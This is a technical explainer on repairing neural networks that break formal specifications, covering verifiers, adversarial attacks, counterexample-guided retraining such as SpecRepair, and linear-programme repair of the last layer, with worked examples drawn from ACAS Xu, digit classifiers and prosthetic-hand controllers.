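# Repairing neural networks that violate formal specifications with convex optimisation and retraining

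## Specifications, violations and repair

Neural network repair means changing a trained network so that it obeys a precisely stated rule that it previously broke. The rule might be that an image classifier keeps its label when the pixels change slightly, or that a collision-avoidance system never advises a turn towards a nearby aircraft. Training does not guarantee that a network obeys such a rule, because it fits the network to a finite set of examples, while the rule usually covers infinitely many inputs. Once a failure is found, repair has to correct it while preserving what the network already does well. The two main methods are to train the network further on the failures, or to treat some of its weights as unknowns in an optimisation problem and solve for them.

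### The network and its scores

A feed-forward network N turns a list of n numbers x (the pixels of an image, say) into a list of m numbers, and it works in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W of weights and adds a vector b of biases. Every unit in the layer then applies an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit with a positive z is on and passes z along unchanged; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. With one hidden layer the whole network is

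N(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

and deeper networks repeat the pattern. All the weights and biases together are the parameters, written θ.

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use an example small enough to compute by hand. The network has one input and three hidden units, with weights −1, 1 and 0.5 and biases 0, −2 and 0. The output weights are 0.5, −0.5 and 1, and the output bias is −0.5. For the input 4, the hidden units receive −4, 2 and 2, the ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 2, and the output is 0 − 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the input −1.5, only the first unit is on, and the output is 0.25. The activation pattern is which units are on and which are off. Inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, on which the network is a linear function. For every negative x, this network computes −0.5x − 0.5.

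In a classifier the m outputs are scores, one per label, and the label with the largest score is the network's answer. Writing y for the scores, "label l wins" means

y_j − y_l ≤ 0 for every other label j

which is m − 1 inequalities, nine of them for a classifier of the ten digits. Each is linear in the scores. (To rule out ties, one asks for a small margin and replaces the 0 by, say, −0.01.) Solvers accept conditions of exactly this kind, which is why so much of the repair literature starts from them.

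### Specifications and counterexamples

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines a property as a set X of inputs and a set Y of permitted outputs. A network N satisfies the property if N(x) lies in Y for every x in X. A specification may contain several properties. A counterexample to a property is an input in X whose output falls outside Y.

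If X is a finite list, we can check the specification by running the network on every input. Suppose the small network must output something between −0.1 and 0.1 on the two inputs −1.5 and −0.5. Its outputs are 0.25 and −0.25, so both inputs are counterexamples. If X is the whole interval between them, in general no finite number of passing tests can show that the network meets the specification. The network outputs exactly 0 at −1, for example, so a tester who tried only that input would miss the violations. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, require the right label on every image along the line from a picture of a handwritten digit to the same picture in fog, which covers every strength of fog. Their regions are polytopes (bounded, with flat faces), described by their corners or by linear inequalities.

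The most common specification for image classifiers is local robustness. For an image x₀ with label l and a distance ε, X contains every image in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε, and Y contains the score lists in which l has the highest score. An adversarial example, an input deliberately changed slightly to make the network err, is then a counterexample. X is a box with one dimension per pixel, so even for a small 784-pixel digit it has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, too many to list. The property constrains the network only near x₀.

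The other standard case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its logic was originally stored in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which its developers tried replacing with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network, as described in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total and five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, the reverse of the usual convention. Which of the 45 networks it uses depends on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation.

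Katz and colleagues specified ten properties for these networks, φ1 to φ10. Repair papers have repeatedly used φ8, which applies to the network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and a large vertical separation. If the intruder is behind and to the right, on nearly the same heading, and both aircraft are flying at between 600 and 1,200 feet per second, the network must output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left". Katz and colleagues found an input that violated this property. The violation matched a discrepancy with the lookup table already seen in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network.

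A counterexample does not always mean that the network is at fault. Property φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. 35 networks violated it, but the violations later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Repair takes the specification as given, so a badly chosen one will lead to a bad repair.

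### Verifiers and attacks

A verifier takes a network and a specification and returns either a proof that the specification holds or a counterexample. This task can be written as minimising f(N(x)) over all x in X, where f is a function of the scores that is non-negative exactly when the scores lie in Y. For the specification "label l wins", f can be the score of l minus the highest other score. If the minimum is at least zero, the specification holds everywhere in X. Otherwise, the x that attains the minimum is the counterexample with the largest violation, as measured by f.

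Checking the network is hard because each unit can be on or off. If every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and easy to check, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. Their tool, Reluplex, delays fixing a unit's state for as long as it can, and in practice it had to consider the two states separately for far fewer units than the network contains. But it still took about eleven hours to find the φ8 counterexample, and it timed out on φ7.

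Verifiers have improved considerably since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still includes ACAS Xu among its benchmarks, now as 186 separate tasks with a limit of 116 seconds each. The first-placed tool, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on the outputs over the whole of X, and where these are too loose it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. A proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Rounding matters for both verification and repair, because proofs usually concern exact arithmetic while a deployed network runs in rounded arithmetic. An output very close to the boundary of Y can therefore fall on either side of it.

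An attack is a cheaper thing. The best known is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, for input x with correct label y. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

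x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The step needs only one gradient computation, and it works because many tiny changes add up. In a linear model with weights w, the step shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. On GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, a step of 0.007 changed the classification of a photograph. That is the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, a maxout network, which uses a different piecewise-linear activation, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

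FGSM produces a counterexample when it succeeds, but its failure is little evidence that the specification holds. It checks a single point of the box, chosen as if the network were linear, and according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) it is designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest possible change. The step lands on the worst point in the box only if the model really is linear, as in logistic regression. Attacks that take many small steps search better, but Boetius and colleagues class all these attacks as falsifiers, which can refute a specification but cannot prove it. The 2026 competition includes a benchmark whose makers planted counterexamples that gradient attacks struggle to find.

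### Repair, and how to measure it

Repair is a change to a trained network after which it meets a specification it broke before. When the layers and units stay as they are, this is a search for new parameters θ′:

minimise J(θ′) subject to N_θ′(x) ∈ Y for every x in X

J is now the objective that keeps the network close to the old one. It can be the training loss or the distance between θ′ and θ, measured as the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ₁ norm) or the largest absolute change (the ℓ∞ norm). Parameter distance is convenient, but it is a proxy for change in behaviour, which is what the user cares about, and a small change to one influential weight can alter many outputs.

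In the small network, for example, Tao and colleagues bring the outputs on −1.5 and −0.5 into the permitted range by changing the first hidden weight from −1 to −0.4 and the output bias from −0.5 to −0.2. The outputs become 0.1 and −0.1, just inside the limits. But the bias affects the output for every input, so the output on 4, which the specification doesn't cover, rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

The repair set contains the inputs on which the repaired network has to be right, and may be a finite list or a collection of regions. Three metrics describe how well a repair worked. Efficacy is the share of the repair set that the repaired network gets right. Drawdown is the accuracy lost on inputs unrelated to the repair set, and a negative value means the network improved there. Generalisation is the accuracy gained on inputs that resemble the repair set but do not belong to it, which is narrower than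 the term's usual meaning in machine learning.

If a digit classifier misclassifies fifty foggy images and repair corrects all fifty, the repair's efficacy is 100%. If the number of correct answers on 1,000 clean digits falls from 965 to 940, the drawdown is 2.5 percentage points. If the number on 1,000 other foggy digits rises from 200 to 600, the generalisation is 40 points. None of these measures is very useful alone. A program that stored the fifty images with their labels and called the old network for every other input would have perfect efficacy and no drawdown, but zero generalisation.

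Strictly, a network with efficacy below 100% has not been repaired, and Sotoudeh and Thakur apply this standard to one of the methods they compare with their own. When the repair set consists of regions, even a perfect score on sampled points only estimates efficacy, and a proof is needed to be certain that it is 100%.

### Convex problems and linear programmes

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Boxes and discs are convex, but a ring is not. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points, as with x². A convex problem asks for the minimum of a convex function over a convex set. The great advantage of such a problem is that any local optimum is also a global one. If a better permitted point existed, the segment towards it would also be permitted and the objective would start falling along it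 at once, so the current point could not be a local optimum. The set of scores permitted by property φ8 is not convex. Scores of 0, 10 and 4 for "clear of conflict", "weak left" and "strong left" are permitted, and so are scores of 10, 0 and 4, provided the remaining two scores are high in both cases. Halfway between these cases the scores are 5, 5 and 4, so the forbidden "strong left" has the lowest score and is chosen.

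A linear programme (LP) is the simplest useful kind of convex problem. It minimises a linear objective c·z over all z with Az ≤ b, a list of linear inequalities. Solvers handle LPs in polynomial time, and if no z meets all the inequalities they establish that too. Absolute values fit in with a small trick: to minimise |z|, add a variable t, require −t ≤ z ≤ t, and minimise t. The small network again provides an example. Keep its hidden layer fixed and let only two numbers vary, the output weight v of the first hidden unit and the output bias c. On the inputs −1.5 and −0.5 that unit outputs 1.5 and 0.5 while the others are off, so the specification becomes

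−0.1 ≤ 1.5v + c ≤ 0.1 and −0.1 ≤ 0.5v + c ≤ 0.1

Subtracting one condition from the other shows that v can be at most 0.2. The old values were v = 0.5 and c = −0.5, and the smallest total change that satisfies all the conditions sets v to 0.2 and c to −0.2. The resulting network computes the same function as the repair by Tao and colleagues, although a different weight has changed.

The choice of unknowns made this an LP. If weights in several layers vary at once, they multiply one another and the hidden units switch on and off, so the problem is no longer convex. Convex methods therefore have to restrict which weights may change, or alter the network so that the problem stays convex. In return, they either find the smallest repair of the permitted kind or show that none exists.

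Retraining needs no such restriction and can adjust every parameter of almost any architecture. It runs gradient descent on the failures, either together with the original data or, in fine-tuning, from the trained weights with only a small new dataset. Guidotti (2021), in *Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, calls it the straightforward method, to be repeated with a verifier until the property holds, but warns that the new network differs from the old one and may misbehave in new ways. If retraining fails, it is also unclear whether a repair was impossible or the learning rate was wrong.

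## Retraining on counterexamples

Retraining needs a supply of failures to train on and a test for when to stop. A verifier can provide both, so most methods alternate between checking and training, in a loop that Boetius and colleagues call counterexample-guided repair:

1. Run a verifier or an attack on the network to look for counterexamples.
2. If a verifier proves that there are none, stop.
3. Otherwise collect the counterexamples and find the correct output for each.
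4. Add them to the training data and train the network further.
5. Return to step 1 with the new network.

An attack can stand in for the verifier in every round except the last, which needs a proof.

Boetius and colleagues give an example with a single parameter, θ. The model N(x) = θ − x must have a non-negative output for every x between 0 and 1, and θ should stay as close to 0 as possible. At θ = 0, the largest violation is at x = 1, where the output is −1. Removing it requires θ to be at least 1, so the repair sets θ to 1. The next check finds no violation, and the loop ends after one correction.

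Correct outputs for the counterexamples are sometimes hard to find. For local robustness it is easy, because every counterexample takes the label of the image at the centre of the box, assuming that ε is too small to change which digit the image shows. It is harder for property φ8 of the collision-avoidance networks, which permits two advisories and does not specify which one should replace the network's answer.

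### Early versions of the loop

The loop goes back at least to 2010, when Pulina and Tacchella applied it to an industrial robot arm in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their network had three hidden units and predicted one coordinate of the arm's tip from its six joint angles. In all 141 training examples that coordinate lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, so the prediction was supposed to stay within that range for every permitted combination of angles. Although the network's typical error on unseen examples was only 2.4 centimetres, the tightest range that Pulina and Tacchella could prove was ±0.575 metres.

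Pulina and Tacchella's verifier replaces the smooth activation function with a staircase of boxes that contains it. If this coarser network stays within the range, so does the real one. An input that takes the coarser network out of range may be a false alarm, in which case the verifier shrinks the boxes and tries again. Pulina and Tacchella suspected that these false alarms marked weak spots in the real network too. They obtained the true position for one of them from a simulator, added it to the data and trained a new network. The provable range shrank to ±0.4 metres, whereas ten comparison networks, each trained with one randomly chosen input added instead, had ranges between ±0.47 and ±0.6. Adding a second false alarm reduced the range to ±0.355, almost the target. Each result comes from a single trained network, but in both rounds that network beat or equalled all ten controls. They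 say they have no theoretical explanation for this.

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) ran the loop of finding counterexamples and retraining without a verifier, on a network that draws boxes around cars in road scenes. No one can specify with linear inequalities which arrays of pixels show a car, so they searched over descriptions of scenes. Their image generator pastes up to three cars onto one of 35 backgrounds, and fourteen numbers control the choice of scene, the cars' positions and qualities such as brightness. Because the generator places the cars, it also supplies the correct boxes for every image. An image counted as a counterexample if precision (the share of predicted boxes that are right) or recall (the share of cars found) fell below 75%.

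The original network's precision and recall were both about 98% on random test images, but 62% and 74% on 750 counterexamples that the generator found by random sampling. Dreossi and colleagues then added 750 other counterexamples to the 1,500 training images, which raised precision on the first set of counterexamples to 76% and recall to 87%. Ordinary augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing images, reached only 69% and 81%.

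They also repeated the loop. Finding enough counterexamples took 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they gave up on the fourth after more than 50 hours. They took this increase as an informal sign of growing assurance. It suggests that failures were becoming rarer, but not necessarily milder. The network that produced the third round's counterexamples had a precision of just 53% on them.

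### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the same idea at a much faster pace, with fresh counterexamples at every training step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss, E is the average over the data, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes of at most ε to each pixel. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against it.

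For the inner part they use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes the FGSM step many times at a smaller size α and returns to the permitted box after each step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection Π brings it back to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04, three upward steps take it to 0.54, 0.58 and 0.62, and the projection brings the last value back to 0.60. Starting from a random point in the box, rather than from the image itself, lets repeated runs explore different parts of the box.

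The outer part replaces each image in a training batch with its attacked version, keeps the correct label and takes an ordinary gradient step on θ. The attacked images are then of little use, because they were computed for weights that have just changed. But the repair loop keeps its old counterexamples and adds new ones.

How well adversarial training works depends on how close the attack comes to the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places in the box, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjecture that no attack based only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledge that an isolated point with much higher loss could exist. So adversarial training does not prove that any specification holds, although it makes networks considerably harder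 to attack. Its objective is also an average, which can be low while a few images still fail, whereas repair treats each violation as a broken constraint.

### SpecRepair

In *SpecRepair*, Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) built a version of the loop that needs no labels for its counterexamples. It works directly with the function f that a verifier minimises, which is negative whenever the scores break the specification. To construct f, they turn each elementary condition into a number that is non-negative when the condition holds. They then take the minimum wherever the specification has an "and", and the maximum wherever it has an "or".

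For φ8, each forbidden advisory j must score no lower than "clear of conflict" (COC) or no lower than "weak left" (WL), since the lowest score wins. Setting ties aside, this gives

f(y) = min over forbidden j of max( y_j − y_COC, y_j − y_WL )

If the two permitted advisories both score 5, "strong left" scores 4 and the rest are high, then f = −1, a violation of size 1. If the permitted advisories score 0 and 10 instead, f = 4 and the specification holds. The set of scores that satisfy the specification is not convex, but retraining does not require convexity.

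The search for counterexamples minimises f(N(x)) over the input box with SHGO, a general-purpose global optimiser that needs the network's outputs but not its gradients. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that repairs succeeded more often when the search continued to the minimum, and so provided severe violations for training, than when it stopped at the first negative value. In a trial of three optimisers on property φ2, one of the others was faster, but SHGO found the worst violations.

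Training then continues with a penalty added to the original loss:

L(θ) + Σᵢ μᵢ · max( 0, −f(N_θ(xᵢ)) )

The loss L is computed on the original data and protects the network's accuracy. Each counterexample xᵢ adds its violation, multiplied by a weight μᵢ, to the total loss, and adds nothing once the network handles it correctly. The weights start at 1. After each training run, the algorithm doubles the weight of every counterexample that still fails, so a violation of size 1 that remains after three runs contributes 8 to the total loss. When the search finds no more counterexamples, the verifier ERAN checks the network. If ERAN finds one that the search missed, the repair resumes, but usually a single call to the verifier is enough.

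The table below gives the results. For ACAS Xu, "accuracy" means agreement with the original network on randomly sampled inputs. For the two image tasks, it means the share of test images classified correctly. Each repair in those tasks had to make the network robust around one image with ε = 0.03. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Task | Repaired | Accuracy before | Median accuracy after | Lowest accuracy after |
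|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 28 of 36 | (100%) | 99.5% | 14.5% |
| MNIST digits | 100 of 100 | 97.8% | 96.0% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88 of 100 | 58.6% | 69.6% | 62.3% |

The ACAS Xu result is less impressive than it seems. All 28 successes concern φ2, the property whose violations had turned out to be acceptable. SpecRepair repaired none of the other three cases, which were φ7, φ8 and a combination of five properties. ERAN was inconclusive on φ7, and the other two exceeded the three-hour limit. The network with 14.5% agreement is hard to explain, because its scores changed by only 0.15 on average, about as much as those of the other repaired networks. Unless the figure is an error, the scores of its competing advisories must be very close together.

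On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by eleven points. Repair includes more training on the original data, which probably accounts for some of that gain. On MNIST, accuracy fell further as the repair set grew. With ten images per repair, all ten repairs succeeded but median accuracy dropped to 93.1%. With 25 images, three of four repairs succeeded. Boetius and colleagues, who also used groups of 25, say that specifications of this size have no practical relevance and serve only to make many experiments feasible.

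nRepair, a method by Dong and colleagues, diverts violating inputs to a modified copy of the network. It repaired 29 of the 36 ACAS Xu cases in a median time of ten seconds, against nearly ten minutes for SpecRepair. But its networks agreed with the originals on only 87.6% of inputs, and it failed on every MNIST group of ten. In this comparison, at least, retraining took longer but preserved the original network better.

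### Whether the loop ends

SpecRepair stops after a fixed number of rounds, even if it has not succeeded. Boetius and colleagues asked whether the loop would always finish without this limit. They treat repair as a robust optimisation problem, with finitely many unknowns but a constraint for each of infinitely many inputs. Each round solves an easier problem, with constraints only for the counterexamples found so far.

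If the loop does end, the result is the best possible repair. The final parameters minimise J under some of the constraints and turn out to satisfy all of them, so adding the missing constraints could not produce anything better. (This assumes that each round really solves its own problem, which gradient descent does not guarantee.)

They prove that the loop ends for linear regression models, linear support vector machines and deep networks without activation functions, if the input set is a polytope and the condition on the output is linear. The proof also assumes a verifier that always returns the worst counterexample. A linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum at a corner, so the worst counterexample is always a corner. Once the constraint for a corner is on the list, that corner cannot fail again, and a polytope has finitely many corners. A similar argument covers linear classifiers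 and single ReLU units when the input set is a box. The number of corners can still be enormous, such as the 2⁷⁸⁴ corners of the box around an image of a digit.

For ReLU networks with an unbounded input set, the repair loop is not guaranteed to terminate. The simplest counterexample is a network with two outputs, ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x), whose sum must be at least 1 for every real number x. The objective J, which the repair minimises, is the first output, so all θ ≥ 0 are equally good and the loop might start at θ = 5. At x = 5 the sum is then 0, its lowest possible value. Correcting this while minimising J requires raising θ to 6 or more, but at θ = 6 the input x = 6 fails, and the same problem recurs after every repair. Setting θ = −1 would satisfy the specification for every x, but the loop keeps moving away from that value. The formal result uses a version with two parameters, in which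 some runs end and others do not, depending on which of several equally good solutions each round selects. A standard fully connected network behaves the same way if the repair may change only one of its parameters.

These results don't cover the most important case, ReLU networks with bounded input sets, which includes local robustness and the usual ACAS Xu properties. Boetius and colleagues leave it open. The argument about corners fails because the worst input can lie anywhere inside the box and can move whenever the weights change. The runaway example fails too, because it requires inputs that grow without bound.

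Most verifiers also stop at the first counterexample they find, and then the loop may never end, even for linear regression on a bounded set. In the earlier example of θ − x, such a verifier could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, then 1/3, always slightly above the current θ and always below 1/2. θ would follow these values and never reach 1. Nothing makes a real verifier choose counterexamples this way, and the experiments showed no sign of it. On most of the MNIST and ACAS Xu networks, stopping early made repair faster. It often took more rounds, but each round took less time. Using an attack for as long as it could find counterexamples was faster still on MNIST, where the attack ran about ten times as fast as the verifier.

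### Objections to retraining

Ordinary retraining may be impossible because the original data is missing, as it is for ACAS Xu. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues replaced it by sampling inputs at random and labelling them with the original network. The median agreement of 99.5% shows that this works well for networks with five inputs. It seems unlikely to work for photographs, since random pixels produce noise. The substitute labels also preserve the original network's mistakes. Pulina and Tacchella tried something similar for their robot arm, labelling the added inputs with the network's own predictions instead of using the simulator. The provable range improved from ±0.575 to ±0.45 metres, compared with ±0.355 metres when they used true positions.

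New errors elsewhere are a more serious problem. Pulina and Tacchella report cases in which adding one training example left their verifier unable to confirm a range it had proved before. In the experiments by Dreossi and colleagues, all four networks from the third round did worse on the first round's counterexamples than the best network from the second round, although the training data still included examples of that kind. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not fall, so the decline was visible only in tests on the old counterexamples. Rechecking the whole specification after every round exposes any property that has been lost, but it does not protect behaviour outside the specification. The MNIST network whose accuracy fell to 69.3% had passed its final verification.

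A third complaint is that success depends on settings users have to guess. DL2, an earlier method by Fischer and colleagues, also adds a penalty for broken rules to the loss, but gives it a fixed weight. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues ran it with five different weights on each of 100 MNIST cases. DL2 repaired ten, and eight of those succeeded with only one of the five weights. SpecRepair avoids this guess by doubling the weights automatically, and it repaired all 100. Users still have to choose the learning rate and the length of each training run, and a very large penalty can overwhelm the part of the loss that protects accuracy.

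A final check by a verifier can supply the guarantee that retraining lacks, but only if the verifier can finish. Recent work therefore tries to train networks that are easier to verify. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on verifying control systems, warns that training on counterexamples alone rarely produces such a network. It recommends certified training, which uses regions that together cover the input set as training data and calculates the loss from the kind of bounds a verifier computes. A valid bound accounts for the worst violation in a region, which an attack can miss, so a good enough bound on every region proves that the network meets the specification. Counterexamples remain useful as an extra term in the loss. For a model of a four-rotor drone, certified training gave a network that was five times faster to verify than one trained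 on counterexamples.

Others have extended the loop to new kinds of specification. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) combine adversarial training with logical rules and allow a different range for each input, which suits a drone's sensors better than a single ε. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes using the loop to train networks that serve as certificates, for example of a control system's stability. Work on repairing existing controllers also continues, for example in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), which reports the combined repair and verification time in hours.

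Even with a verifier, retraining can fail on a model that could be repaired. Boetius and colleagues showed this with small linear regression models that predict where a key sits in a sorted database. Under the stricter of two limits on the prediction error, retraining with SpecRepair made 58% of the models meet the specification. Each model has only one input, so the worst violation is always at one end of an interval, and two constraints per property are enough to express the repair as a quadratic programme, a convex problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Solving it directly raised the success rate to 72%. Since the solver finds a repair whenever one exists, the remaining 28% were impossible to repair, and retraining had missed an existing repair for at least 14% of the models.

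## Repairing the last layer by convex optimisation

A solver could repair the database regression models whenever a repair existed, because their outputs were linear in the parameters. Freezing every layer except the last gives a deep network the same property. For any given input, the frozen layers always pass the same numbers to the last layer, and these numbers are the feature vector v. One run of the network gives v, which then stays constant throughout the repair, however nonlinear the layers that produced it. The score of label j is

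y_j = w_j · v + b_j

where w_j contains the weights for that label and b_j is its bias. The inequalities that make a label win are therefore linear in the weights and biases too, and the values that satisfy them form a convex set.

### The standard linear programme

Writing Ŵ and b̂ for the new weights and biases, the repair problem is

minimise ‖Ŵ − W‖ + ‖b̂ − b‖

subject to (ŵ_l − ŵ_j) · v + b̂_l − b̂_j ≥ m

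with one such inequality for every repair input (features v, correct label l) and every other label j, where m is the margin by which the correct label has to win. The trick for absolute values makes the objective linear. For the ℓ₁ norm, every weight and bias gets its own extra variable t, and the solver minimises their sum. For the ℓ∞ norm, a single t bounds all the weight changes and another bounds the bias changes. Both versions are exact. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, wrote that the absolute values ruled out an LP in the ℓ₁ case and used a slower verification tool for it, but the extra variables make that unnecessary.

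With n labels and p features, the LP has np + n unknown weights and biases, plus the variables for the norm. Each repair input adds n − 1 inequalities. A digit classifier with 150 features therefore has 1,510 unknowns and nine inequalities per image, which is a small problem. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur tried the standard LP on a much larger network, an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. With 768 features and 1,000 labels, it has 769,000 unknowns and 999 inequalities per image. The solver ran out of memory beyond 700 images, which already require about 700,000 inequalities with over a billion coefficients in total. Nawas and colleagues avoided this with a smaller LP that changes only the weights of labels in the repair set.

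A condition containing "or" cannot be written as a single LP. Property φ8 of the collision-avoidance networks permits two advisories, so each LP must fix which one the network should output on each counterexample. Trying every combination for k counterexamples requires solving up to 2ᵏ LPs.

The features must also be known numbers. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method for removing unfair decisions that starts from the same ℓ₁ objective for the last layer but lets the features vary. The constraints then contain products of unknown weights and unknown features, and the method has to replace these products with bounds before a solver can handle the constraints.

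### A worked example

Suppose a network has two features and two labels, A and B. The weights for A are (1, 0), those for B are (0, 1), and the biases stay at zero. An input with v = (1, 2) belongs to A but scores 1 for A and 2 for B. To make A win by 0.1, the repair has to raise its lead from −1 to 0.1. If a₁ and a₂ are the changes to A's weights, and d₁ and d₂ those to B's, the only constraint is

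a₁ + 2a₂ − d₁ − 2d₂ ≥ 1.1

Changing either label's second weight by one unit moves the lead by two, twice as much as changing a first weight. The least total change is therefore 1.1 / 2 = 0.55, which the solver can make by either raising A's second weight or lowering B's. The least ℓ∞ change moves all four weights by the same amount t, each in the direction that helps A. The lead then grows by 6t, so t = 1.1 / 6, or about 0.183.

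The table compares these repairs on the repaired input and on a second input, which has features (1, 1.5) and belongs to B. The original network classified this second input correctly.

| Network | Weights for A | Weights for B | Scores on (1, 2) | Scores on (1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | A 1, B 2 | A 1, B 1.5 |
| Least ℓ₁ change | (1, 0.55) | (0, 1) | A 2.1, B 2 | A 1.825, B 1.5 |
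| Least ℓ∞ change | (1.183, 0.183) | (−0.183, 0.817) | A 1.55, B 1.45 | A 1.458, B 1.042 |
| Least ℓ₁ change that also keeps (1, 1.5) in B | (−0.7, 1.4) | (0, 1) | A 2.1, B 2 | A 1.4, B 1.5 |

Both minimal repairs flip the second input to A, because no constraint covers it. Adding it to the repair set prevents this, but raises the total change from 0.55 to 3.1 and makes the network's decision rule very different. The original network output A whenever the first feature was larger. The network in the last row outputs A when the second feature is more than 1.75 times the first, so the input (1, 0.5) moves from A to B.

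Goldberger and colleagues saw how much the choice of norm matters on a real network, a digit classifier with 1,500 weights in its last layer. Its training data included 100 watermarks, odd images with peculiar labels that let an owner recognise a copy of the network. For each watermark, they computed the smallest last-layer change that would give it a different label, which is mathematically the same task as a repair. For one watermark that they plotted, the ℓ₁ solution changed a single weight by about 35, whereas the ℓ∞ solution changed almost all the weights, each by at most 0.32. The ℓ₁ result is expected, because with k inequalities there is always an optimal ℓ₁ solution that changes at most k weights.

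Accuracy on ordinary digits was 97% before any watermarks were removed. Removing one watermark with the ℓ₁ norm reduced it to 94% on average and 56% in the worst case. With the ℓ∞ norm it was always between 86% and 88%. A large change to one weight probably does much less harm if the corresponding feature is zero on most images. Removing five watermarks at once reduced average accuracy to 86% with ℓ₁ and 59% with ℓ∞. Removing all 100 with ℓ∞ reduced accuracy to 5%, which is worse than guessing.

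They also ran last-layer repair in a loop with a verifier on a collision-avoidance network that should have advised a weak turn or none. The first two repairs each changed one weight and the third changed two, by no more than about 0.003. After several days the verifier was still checking the third repair and they stopped the run, so verification was evidently harder than solving for the new weights.

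### Controllers for prosthetic hands

Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2019), in *Repairing Learned Controllers with Convex Optimization*, used convex repair on controllers for prosthetic hands, an approach that Guidotti and Leofante also applied to hybrid image classifiers. Sensors on the skin measure the activity of the wearer's muscles, and the controller turns these readings x into a command for each movement, such as a power grasp:

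f(x) = w · Φ(x), where Φ(x) = √2 cos(Ωx + β)

The entries of Ω and β are fixed random numbers, and the D components of Φ(x) are called random Fourier features. Training fits only w, by least squares with a penalty on large weights. The controller is thus a network with one fixed random hidden layer, a cosine activation, and a last layer that an LP can repair.

When the wearer tenses a muscle harder than during training, the hand should keep gripping at full strength. But cosines rise and fall, so the command can drop just when the wearer wants more force. Collecting extra training data would mean asking people to strain their muscles repeatedly, which Guidotti and colleagues wanted to avoid. They assumed instead that a stronger grasp moves the readings further along the straight line from the average resting position x_rest through the average position x_a for that action. The specification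 is then

f_a( x_rest + t (x_a − x_rest) ) ≥ a_max for every t > 1

up to the limit of the sensors, where a_max is the full command and t = 1 is the strongest activation seen in training. Guidotti and colleagues call a violation an intent mismatch. Their method, LP-Repair, is a counterexample-guided loop with an LP in place of training. Each round evaluates the controller at evenly spaced points along the line for each action, adds the constraint f ≥ a_max at the worst violation on each line, and solves the LP for new weights.

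The LP minimises the ℓ₁ change in w plus the absolute errors on a sample of the training data, so it protects accuracy much as SpecRepair's original loss does. It also requires the command to be zero at the centre of the resting data and within a tolerance δ of a_max at the centre of each action's data. The objective also includes δ to keep the tolerance small.

Guidotti and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets of 320 samples each, recorded from human subjects at rest and while performing three movements. The table gives mean squared errors on the training data for power grasping, where the full command is 1. The LP included every tenth or every fiftieth training sample.

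| Features (D) | Error before | Error after (every 10th sample) | Time | Error after (every 50th sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0140 | 0.4370 | 7 s | 0.5177 |
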